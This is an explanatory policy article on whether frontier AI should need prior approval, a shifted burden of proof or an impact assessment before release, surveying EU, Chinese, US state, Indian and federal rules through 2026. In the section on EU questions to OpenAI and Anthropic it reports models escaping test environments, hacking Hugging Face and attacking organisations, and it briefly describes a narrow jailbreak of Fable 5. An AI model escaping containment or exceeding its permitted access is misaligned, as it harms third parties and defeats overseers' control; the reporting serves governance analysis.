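# Prior approval or impact assessment: what should be required before advanced AI is deployed

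## How does prior approval differ from a shifted burden of proof and from an impact assessment?

Prior approval is a rule that an activity may not begin until an authorised body has judged its risks acceptable. A new medicine, for example, cannot be sold until a regulator has licensed it. Most other products, such as chairs, can go on sale without approval, and if a chair collapses and injures someone, that person can sue. Lawyers call the licence an *ex ante* control, because it operates before any harm, and the lawsuit an *ex post* remedy. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, treat these as a government's two basic strategies for dealing with an uncertain risk, and add that it can use both at once.

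*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2024) argues that advanced AI should need a licence before release, as medicines do, rather than being sold without one, as chairs are. It notes that policymakers and even some leading AI developers have also called for licences. But a law can also require a good deal of developers before release without making them ask permission, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating these different requirements as the same.

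### The AI terms

The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers train them on a broad range of text and other data, and people then adapt them to many different tasks. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term for highly capable models of this kind that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They chose "could" because many of the rules they proposed would apply before anyone knew what a given model was able to do. They excluded narrow systems, such as a program that only searches for toxic molecules, and conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulatory use. Laws differ in which models they cover.

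Deployment means making a system available for use. Often the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and gives customers access through a chatbot or an interface that other companies' software can send requests to. The developer may instead publish the model for anyone to download, after which it has no practical way to recall the copies. Internal deployment, where the company's own staff use the model, also counts.

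A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, testers might give the model a replica of a company's network and see whether it can break in. Whether a customer could use that ability depends on the safeguards, which are measures that limit what a model does or who can use it, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, monitoring accounts and restricting access. Anderljung and colleagues thought that in many cases the right decision would be to deploy the model with suitable safeguards, a middle option between unrestricted release and no release.

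### Three rules and one case

Of the rules that a legislature might impose on a release, an impact assessment is the least strict. It requires the developer to study and record the likely effects before release. The duty ends there, so a developer that records a grave risk can still release the model and comply with the rule.

A shifted burden of proof is stricter than an impact assessment. The developer can begin without permission, but it must be able to justify the safety of its system, and it loses if that justification fails when challenged. The law sets a substantive test, such as "no unreasonable risk of mass harm", and a developer that fails the test is in breach however thorough its paperwork. Prior approval is the strictest of the three. It requires the same sort of justification, but an authorised body must accept it before the developer can begin. Malgieri and Pasquale write that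 under licensing, a product is unlawful until the company behind it has proven otherwise. They contrast this with the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's data-protection law, which sets principles such as fairness but does not require prior administrative authorisation for high-risk data processing.

A hypothetical case shows how the three differ. A developer has finished a model that writes and runs computer code, and wants to release it on 1 June. Its testers spend April checking whether the model can break into a hospital's network without human help. In most runs it fails. In a few it gets far into the network and then stalls, and the testers cannot agree whether a patient attacker with better tools could get it to complete the break-in. On 1 May the developer sends all of this to the regulator. By 1 June the regulator has not replied.

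If the law requires only an impact assessment, the developer may release the model that day. Its file has to record that the tests were inconclusive, and with that on paper the duty is done. The regulator may object that the study was shoddy, if it was, but has no ground for objecting to the risk. Should an attacker then use the model to shut down a hospital, the loss stays with the hospital and its patients unless they can win a lawsuit under ordinary liability law, where they would normally have to do the proving. (The assessment might help them there, as a record of what the developer knew.)

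Under a burden-shifting standard, the developer may also release the model on 1 June. If the regulator opens the file on 10 June and challenges the release, the developer must show that the model meets the legal test. The inconclusive results that did not prevent release are now enough to make the developer lose the case, and it must then withdraw the model, pay a penalty, or do whatever else the statute provides. If the attack on the hospital came on 5 June, the developer must answer for it, and doubt counts against the developer, though how much it pays depends on the remedies in the statute. The hospital has still lost its systems, and if the developer published the model for download, a withdrawal order covers only the copies that the developer controls.

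Under prior approval, the developer may not release the model on 1 June or later until the regulator approves it. Until then, nobody can use an authorised release to attack a hospital. The loss now comes from waiting, and it falls on the developer and its would-be customers, who may include hospitals that wanted to use the model to find security holes in their own networks. If the regulator approves the model in September and an attack follows in October, the approval does not by itself determine who pays for the damage. A legislature has to decide whether a licence shields its holder from liability.

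Some schemes treat a regulator's silence as consent after a fixed period, perhaps ninety days. They resemble prior approval but lack its defining feature, which is that deployment is prohibited unless the regulator decides to allow it. In the invented case, the developer could release the model at the end of July even if nobody had read the file.

### What "burden of proof" covers

Advocates of the burden-shifting standard and of prior approval both say they want to put the burden of proof on the developer. The phrase combines four things that a legislature can set separately. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decider, so doubt counts against whoever has that burden. The standard of proof is how sure the decider must be. The default rule determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive or the authority says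 nothing.

Official texts also blur the burden of production with the burden of persuasion. In the press release announcing its guidelines on precaution, the European Commission (2000) referred to assigning "responsibility – or the burden of proof – for producing the scientific evidence". That is the burden of production. A company can meet it by submitting ten thousand pages of test results, but that doesn't determine who loses if the results are inconclusive.

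By default, American courts require the person who wants something from the court to do the persuading. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents and a school system disputed a child's individual education plan under a statute that did not specify who bore the burden of persuasion. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that the burden lay "where it usally falls, upon the party seeking relief" (Oyez, 2005).

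If an AI statute did not say who bears the burden of proof, an American court would presumably place it on whoever wanted a model off the market.

The effect of shifting the burden of persuasion depends on the standard of proof, so debating who should bear the burden is of little use until the standard is specified. Let *p* be the decision-maker's probability that a model's risk is acceptable, and let *s* be the standard. If the developer bears the burden, it wins only when *p* is greater than *s*. If the regulator bears the burden of showing that the risk is unacceptable, it wins only when 1 − *p* is greater than *s*. If *s* is one half ("more likely than not"), the two arrangements differ only when the evidence is perfectly balanced. If *s* is 0.95, they differ whenever *p* is between 0.05 and 0.95, which covers nearly every hard case. Suppose the regulator in the invented case ends up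 70 per cent confident that the risk is acceptable. If the developer bears the burden, it wins under "more likely than not" but loses under a 95 per cent standard. If the regulator bears the burden under the 95 per cent standard, the developer wins.

The three rules on the ladder combine the settings like this:

| | Impact assessment | Burden-shifting standard | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
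| Who supplies evidence | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who must persuade | Nobody before release; afterwards, normally whoever sues | Developer, once someone challenges the system | Developer, before release |
| Standard of proof | None for the release itself | Whatever the law sets | Whatever the law sets |
| If the authority is silent | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead | Release may not go ahead |
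| If the evidence is inconclusive | Release may go ahead | Developer loses a challenge | Authority refuses |

Under a burden-shifting standard, then, silence favours the developer and doubt defeats it. The other two rules treat silence and doubt alike.

Many writers use "burden-shifting" in a wider sense that includes prior approval. The law professor Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), counts licensing, permitting and preapproval programmes, including the American review of new drugs, as examples of shifting the burden of proof on safety to private firms. This is reasonable, since a licence applicant does have to persuade the regulator. The political scientist Vogel likewise observes that prior-approval rules for medicines, pesticides and food additives generally require the manufacturer to show that its product is not dangerous. The ladder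 needs the narrower sense, in which the developer carries the burden but may start without permission. European practice allows for this. According to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, consumers must in most cases show that a product on the market is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. But when authorities take a precautionary measure, they may require the producer to prove the absence of danger, case by case and never for all products in general.

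### The precautionary principle

These ideas come from an older argument about the environment. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces the precautionary principle to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and says it was apparently first recognized internationally in the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982). One paragraph of the Charter contains something like the ladder, with stricter requirements for more dangerous activities. Activities that may disturb nature need a prior assessment of their consequences. For activities likely to pose a significant risk, the proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and where the possible harms "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". States are to avoid altogether any activities likely to cause irreversible damage. Like a licensing system,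 the Charter puts the burden of proof on proponents and blocks activities by default when that burden isn't met, but it names no authority to judge what they present.

The Wingspread Statement of 1998, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin, dropped the gradations. It called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even without full scientific proof of cause and effect, and it put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Sunstein comments that everything then depends on what the proponent must show, which the Statement does not specify.

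Wiener and Rogers distinguish three versions of the precautionary principle. The mildest says that uncertainty does not justify inaction. They accept this but point out that it leaves open what to do, since decisions are always uncertain. A more aggressive version says that uncertainty justifies action. The most aggressive says that uncertainty requires shifting both the burden and the standard of proof, so that the law forbids a risky activity until its proponent shows that the risk is nil or acceptable. Prior approval for AI derives from this last version. Wiener and Rogers see an advantage in the shift, because it may draw information from whoever can supply it most cheaply, but they warn that too demanding a standard would amount to over-regulation.

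A list by the law professor Richard Stewart, which Sunstein quotes, sorts the versions by the tool that the regulator picks up:

- Nonpreclusion: a lack of scientific certainty should not prevent regulation of an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm.
- Margin of safety: regulators should hold activities below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- Best available technology: those who run an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm must use the best available technology, unless its supporters can show no appreciable risk.
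- Prohibition: the law forbids such an activity, unless its supporters can show no appreciable risk.

The technology requirement and the prohibition place the same burden of proof on an activity's supporters and differ only in what happens when the supporters fail to meet it. If an AI developer could not show that its model was safe, the technology requirement would make it add the best known safeguards, while the prohibition would stop it from releasing the model. Placing the burden on the developer therefore does not by itself rule out release.

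### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the mild versions of the precautionary principle as sensible and close to truisms. He objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Sunstein thinks this rule "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because every option carries risks. He considers that a worse defect than the usual complaint, which is that the rule costs too much.

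One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. A proposal to cut the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over 200 million dollars a year and saved perhaps five lives annually, or perhaps more than a hundred. Precaution seems to support the cut but also to count against it, because the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would drive people from local water systems to private wells with worse contamination. Similarly, a ban on nuclear power guards against a reactor accident but probably means burning more coal. Wiener and Rogers add that the principle "could swallow itself", because a regulation is also a human activity and its proponents would have to prove it safe before anyone could adopt it.

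Sunstein argues that people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They give more weight to losses from a new activity than to the benefits forgone by stopping it, and when they overlook those benefits, it seems clear what the principle requires. He grants that people reasonably pay to avoid rare disasters: most would rather lose 20 dollars for certain than take a one per cent chance of losing 1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. But he denies that this justifies the strong principle, since both allowing an activity and stopping it may risk a rare disaster.

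One reply is to restrict the rule to the gravest harms. Sachs declines to adopt the Wingspread wording because it lacks the word "serious", and he thinks a workable principle needs some threshold of seriousness before the burden shifts. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a UN statement on environment and development, uses the phrase "serious or irreversible damage", and a legislature could go further and confine the rule to catastrophe. The critics leave some room for this. Sunstein remarks that a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion harm makes no sense "unless the harm would be truly catastrophic". Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, rejects the strong versions of the principle as unsound, but wants regulators to consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead.

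Sachs also argues that a principle of one or two sentences was never meant to serve as a statute. Legislation specifies what the proponent must prove, and it can let the proponent meet that burden by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks, as the World Charter did. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the charge of paralysis, because a developer subject to a licensing law for one class of models knows what it has to do. The part of Sunstein's objection that remains is that legislators should count the harm of withholding a model as well as the harm of releasing it.

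Restricting the rule to catastrophic harm helps most when only one of the two choices, release or delay, could cause such harm. That may well be true in the invented case, if the worst result of release is a wave of attacks on hospitals and the worst result of delay is a few months without a useful tool. The restriction helps much less if defenders need the withheld model against an attacker who already has something as good. Release and delay could then both cause the kind of harm that triggers the rule, and somebody has to compare them.

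## What do the laws of Europe, China and the American states require before release?

China is the only one of these jurisdictions where officials must accept a general-purpose AI service before its public launch. They mostly check what the service says to its users, not whether it could help someone break into a hospital's network. In the European Union, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, can now block a release in an emergency. California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and test results, but neither state lets officials block a release. India announced a permission rule in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later.

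| Rule | What the developer must file | With whom, and when | Who can refuse before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most advanced general-purpose models | A notice, a safety framework and a report on the model | The Commission; the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later | The Commission, by emergency order only |
| EU, high-risk uses such as hiring | A conformity assessment | Usually the developer's own file, before sale | An outside certifier, for some products |
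| China, public generative AI services | A security assessment and test materials | The internet regulator, before launch | The regulator |
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on the model | The public, by the day of release | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as in California | The public and a state office | Nobody |
| India, advisory of 1 March 2024 | A request for permission | The central government, before release | The government, for two weeks |

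### The European Union's rules for advanced models

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties for model developers on those who make general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the market or society. The Act presumes this risk once a model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). That threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

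Article 52 of the Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will, so officials can learn of a model while it is still in training. Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, then requires the developer to test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders. The article does not require the developer to get permission before release, and it does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

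The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, goes further on the second point. Signing is voluntary, but under Article 55 a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Most of the relevant developers have signed.

A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each systemic risk, the framework defines tiers of measurable capability, at least one of which must be above what the model has reached. It also describes the safeguards each tier would require and justifies why a model that stays within these rules is acceptably safe. Before releasing a model, the signatory works out how it could cause harm, tests it, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The signatory then compares the results with its own criteria, adding a safety margin. It may proceed if the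 risk is acceptable; otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment.

The Code's safety margin has to allow for "under-elicitation", the possibility that testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. In the case of the coding model that sometimes gets far into a replica of a hospital's network and then stalls, the testers disagree about whether a patient attacker with better tools could finish the break-in. Under the Code, that doubt should count against release. But the developer chooses the size of the margin, applies it to its own results, and decides whether to release the model.

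The experts had little settled science to draw on when they left this choice to the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and lists unsolved problems in both accepting risk and deciding to deploy. (Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code.) A regulator that wanted to set the tiers itself would face the same difficulty.

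The developer explains its decision in a model report. The report must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The European Commission gets all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and a comparison of the risks with and without the safeguards. It also gets any available reports from outside evaluators.

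The deadline, though, gives nobody time to review the report before release. According to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's safety rules, the report is due "by the time" the model goes on the market. The developer may send it up to 15 business days late if officials consider it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report at once. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding, but the test results can be left for the full report. By then, a developer that has published its model for download can no longer recall it.

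Officials should see the safety framework a little earlier, because a signatory must confirm it at least two weeks before the release and then hand it over within five business days. But the framework mainly describes how the company judges its models in general, so it would not contain the results of the hospital tests.

The Code therefore requires more than an impact assessment, because a developer that records a grave risk and releases the model anyway breaks its commitments. It is closer to a burden-shifting standard in which the developer sets the test.

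### What the Commission can do

The Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it request safeguards once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Under the same article it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

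European Commission officials write in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of questions and answers, that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" because their first tool of choice is still "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. They reserve their formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the detailed procedure. Evaluators may require access to the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the full access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot see what they test.

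The regulation also gives the Commission the closest thing in EU law to a veto over a frontier model. Before opening any formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must make a *prima facie* (at first sight) finding that the developer has infringed the Act.

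This still falls short of prior approval, because the developer can release the model unless the Commission objects. Suppose the Commission hears in May about the model with the inconclusive hospital tests. To stop the 1 June release, it would have to find an apparent breach, such as inadequate testing or a failure to mitigate a known risk. Inconclusive evidence would not be enough by itself. The Commission would also have to act before it had the model report, though it could demand the test results early if it knew to ask for them.

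The Act shifts the full burden of producing evidence to the developer, but only part of the burden of persuasion. A developer must justify its decision in the report, and one outside the Code must demonstrate its compliance. Before it can fine a company, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for an answer, and the regulation refers to the information "necessary to prove an infringement". On that wording, the Commission bears the burden of persuasion when it seeks to punish.

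### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious use of these powers concerns models that escaped during testing, before release. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

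In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information. It asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests and said that officials were assessing the replies.

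Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to a model still in testing. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

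The Act's text supports both readings. Article 55 obliges developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale, which would make little sense if the Act didn't cover anything before release. But the exemption is part of the definition of a model, so a company can argue that it had no "model" in the legal sense and that the duties didn't apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* partly addresses internal deployment by treating a model as covered if a company uses it in processes essential to providing a product or service to others. That helps little with a research model that no customer depends on. A court may have to settle the matter if the Commission goes ahead.

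Several civil-society groups think the larger weakness is that officials rely on what developers tell them. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as those about computing use and test results. The experts who led the drafting of the Code raised a similar worry when they published it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they call for a safety unit of 100 people within a team of 200 for the whole Act. They say they drafted the rules for only about 5 to 15 companies, and warn that hundreds of models may cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years. An office too small to verify 15 companies' reports after release could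 not approve hundreds of models beforehand.

### High-risk uses in the EU

The same Act does require companies to complete a conformity assessment before selling their AI systems for certain sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and remote biometric identification. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

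For most of the listed uses, this check is compulsory, but the company carries it out itself and nobody else can refuse approval. An outside certifier, called a notified body, is involved for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices whose safety laws already require one. Where the certifier has to agree, the rule amounts to prior approval by a private organisation that a government has authorised.

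None of this is binding yet. Mondaq reported that the Commission proposed moving the deadline for the listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The EU has since adopted the change in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

From the earlier of those dates, certain organisations must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is an impact assessment in the strict sense, before they start using the listed systems. They will complete a standard template and notify a market surveillance authority of the results. Someone selling a program that ranks job applicants will have to finish a formal assessment before the first sale, while the developer of the frontier model it runs on may send its test results three weeks after release.

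### China's registration system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice covers almost any chatbot open to the public. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Formally this is a filing duty. Article 17 does not mention a licence, though under Article 23 providers must obtain any licence required by other laws or regulations. In practice the regulator's local office examines the materials and runs its own tests, and the national office reviews the result. The company launches the service only once it is registered, so if the regulator does not respond, the service stays unreleased, as it would under prior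 approval.

The tests follow a technical document of February 2024, on which the authorities then based a national standard, GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025. The document sorts the dangers into 31 kinds and sets numerical quotas:

- For the training data, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
- For the answers, the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
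- For refusals, testers put at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent.
- For excessive caution, they put at least 300 questions that it ought to answer, some of them about Chinese politics, history and culture. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

The last quota prevents a company from passing by having its model refuse every question with a political word in it.

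The regulator is looking for 31 dangers. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting the overthrow of the state, promoting separatism or terrorism, and spreading obscene material. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as breaches of trade secrets, violations of people's rights including privacy, and inaccurate answers in fields like medicine where users need reliable ones. Nearly all of these dangers concern the content of the training data and the model's answers. None of the quotas measures whether a model can break into a computer network, help a non-expert make a biological weapon or evade human control, and the inconclusive hospital tests would not count towards them.

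The pass rates suit that purpose. A model can answer 100 of 1,000 test questions unacceptably and still meet the quota. A legislature might tolerate a ten per cent failure rate for rude or inaccurate answers, but not for instructions on making a pathogen. To use the same procedure against catastrophic misuse, a regulator would need different tests and a much stricter standard.

The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal deployment, however capable the model is.

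China's experience suggests that a state can run an approval system for generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and Chinese developers kept releasing competitive models during that time. This is weaker evidence that approval would work for frontier risks, because checking a thousand answers against a list is far easier than establishing what a determined attacker could do with a model.

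Some people inside China's AI industry and research institutes want the second kind of test as well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from a group based mainly at Chinese institutions, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and other companies. The document, which disclaims any official standing, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and a means of shutting the system down. It also finds that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it examined had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment and limiting what AI systems are permitted to do.

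### California and New York

In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk in terms of events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send a state emergency office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

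No one has to approve these documents before release. The developer of the hospital-hacking model could publish a summary of its mixed results on 1 June and release the model the same day, and the state's attorney general would have no grounds to object to the risk itself.

SB 53 goes beyond an impact assessment in one respect, by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. If the developer promises there not to release any model above some threshold without a particular safeguard, releasing one anyway breaks the law, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. The developer can weaken the promise, but it must then publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. As with the European Code, the company writes the test and the law makes it binding. The two overlap enough that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could write one sample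 document with both in mind. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the European Code and secondarily on SB 53. The European rules go further by letting officials inspect a model and order it off the market.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the state legislature in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and replaced most of the bill's text with provisions modelled on California's. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also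 has some provisions that California's lacks, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new state office to oversee developers.

Even the original prohibition would not have been prior approval, since a developer could have released its model without asking anyone. It would not clearly have been a burden-shifting standard either. The bill set a substantive test, but it did not make the developer prove that it had passed, so in an American court the attorney general would probably have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. With the hospital tests inconclusive, the state might well have lost. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a similar prohibition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In both states, then, legislators voted for a limit on acceptable risk and the governor kept it out of the law. (Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB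 1405, concern private reviewers of AI systems.)

### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to label such models as fallible. The advisory followed a public row over an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot had given about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

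Founders and investors immediately protested that the rule would stop Indian start-ups from launching anything. Within days the responsible minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that it was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although the text contained no such exception. On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that still required labels but no longer required permission.

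The advisory called for permission before release but set out almost no procedure for granting it. It did not specify how much testing would make a model reliable, what evidence an applicant should send, or how long the government had to answer. Lawyers also doubted that an advisory could create a binding licensing duty. A developer who wanted to comply in those two weeks could not tell whether its model needed permission or what it would have to show to get it.

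## Has the United States begun to license AI models in practice?

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model, and the executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 disclaims any such requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued a directive that took Anthropic's most capable public model off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI withheld a new model from the public at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right now say that the country in effect licenses AI models. They have a good case for the models concerned. Developers may still release other models unless the government intervenes, but they have little way of knowing when it will.

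### From 90 days of access to 30

The order goes back to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to the government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies. By May the White House had drafted an order under which developers could give federal agencies access to such models for up to 90 days before other partners got them. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed it hours before the ceremony. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it" and said it might get in the way of America's lead over China.

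PPC Land (2026), drawing on Politico and Axios, lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks among the opponents and OpenAI among the supporters. Some critics feared that 90 days would delay products or keep companies from sharing models with allied governments that run their own tests. The order that Trump signed twelve days later cut the period to 30 days. The draft already contained the clause disclaiming a licence, so the clause was not a concession to the opponents.

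Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), first directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyberattack and defence capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals-intelligence service, decides which models qualify. Officials then work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access. A hospital or water company chosen as a trusted partner could use the model to find security flaws in its own systems before attackers could use the same model.

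The 30 days run before the partners get the model, and the order doesn't specify how long they may then have it before the public does. The test also looks only at cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had weak hacking abilities.

Under the disclaimer in Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Fortune reported that the White House also insisted on social media that it was not overseeing all new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets the clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But the clause covers only what officials may do under that section. Section 5 preserves agencies'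 powers under other laws and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards added for public use. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped the company attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

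At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department, which administers most American export controls. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Mondaq, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to limit access to American citizens only, so it switched both models off for everyone.

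The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a narrow jailbreak that involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in downplaying the finding.

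On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune reported, but left Fable 5 restricted. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day, nineteen days after the suspension. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. In an X post reported by Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He was not using the word in its technical sense, in which an aligned model does what its developers intend.

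### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day as the second letter to Anthropic, but released it only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post because OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which quotes all three statements, argues that the green light formalised a practice of government approval.

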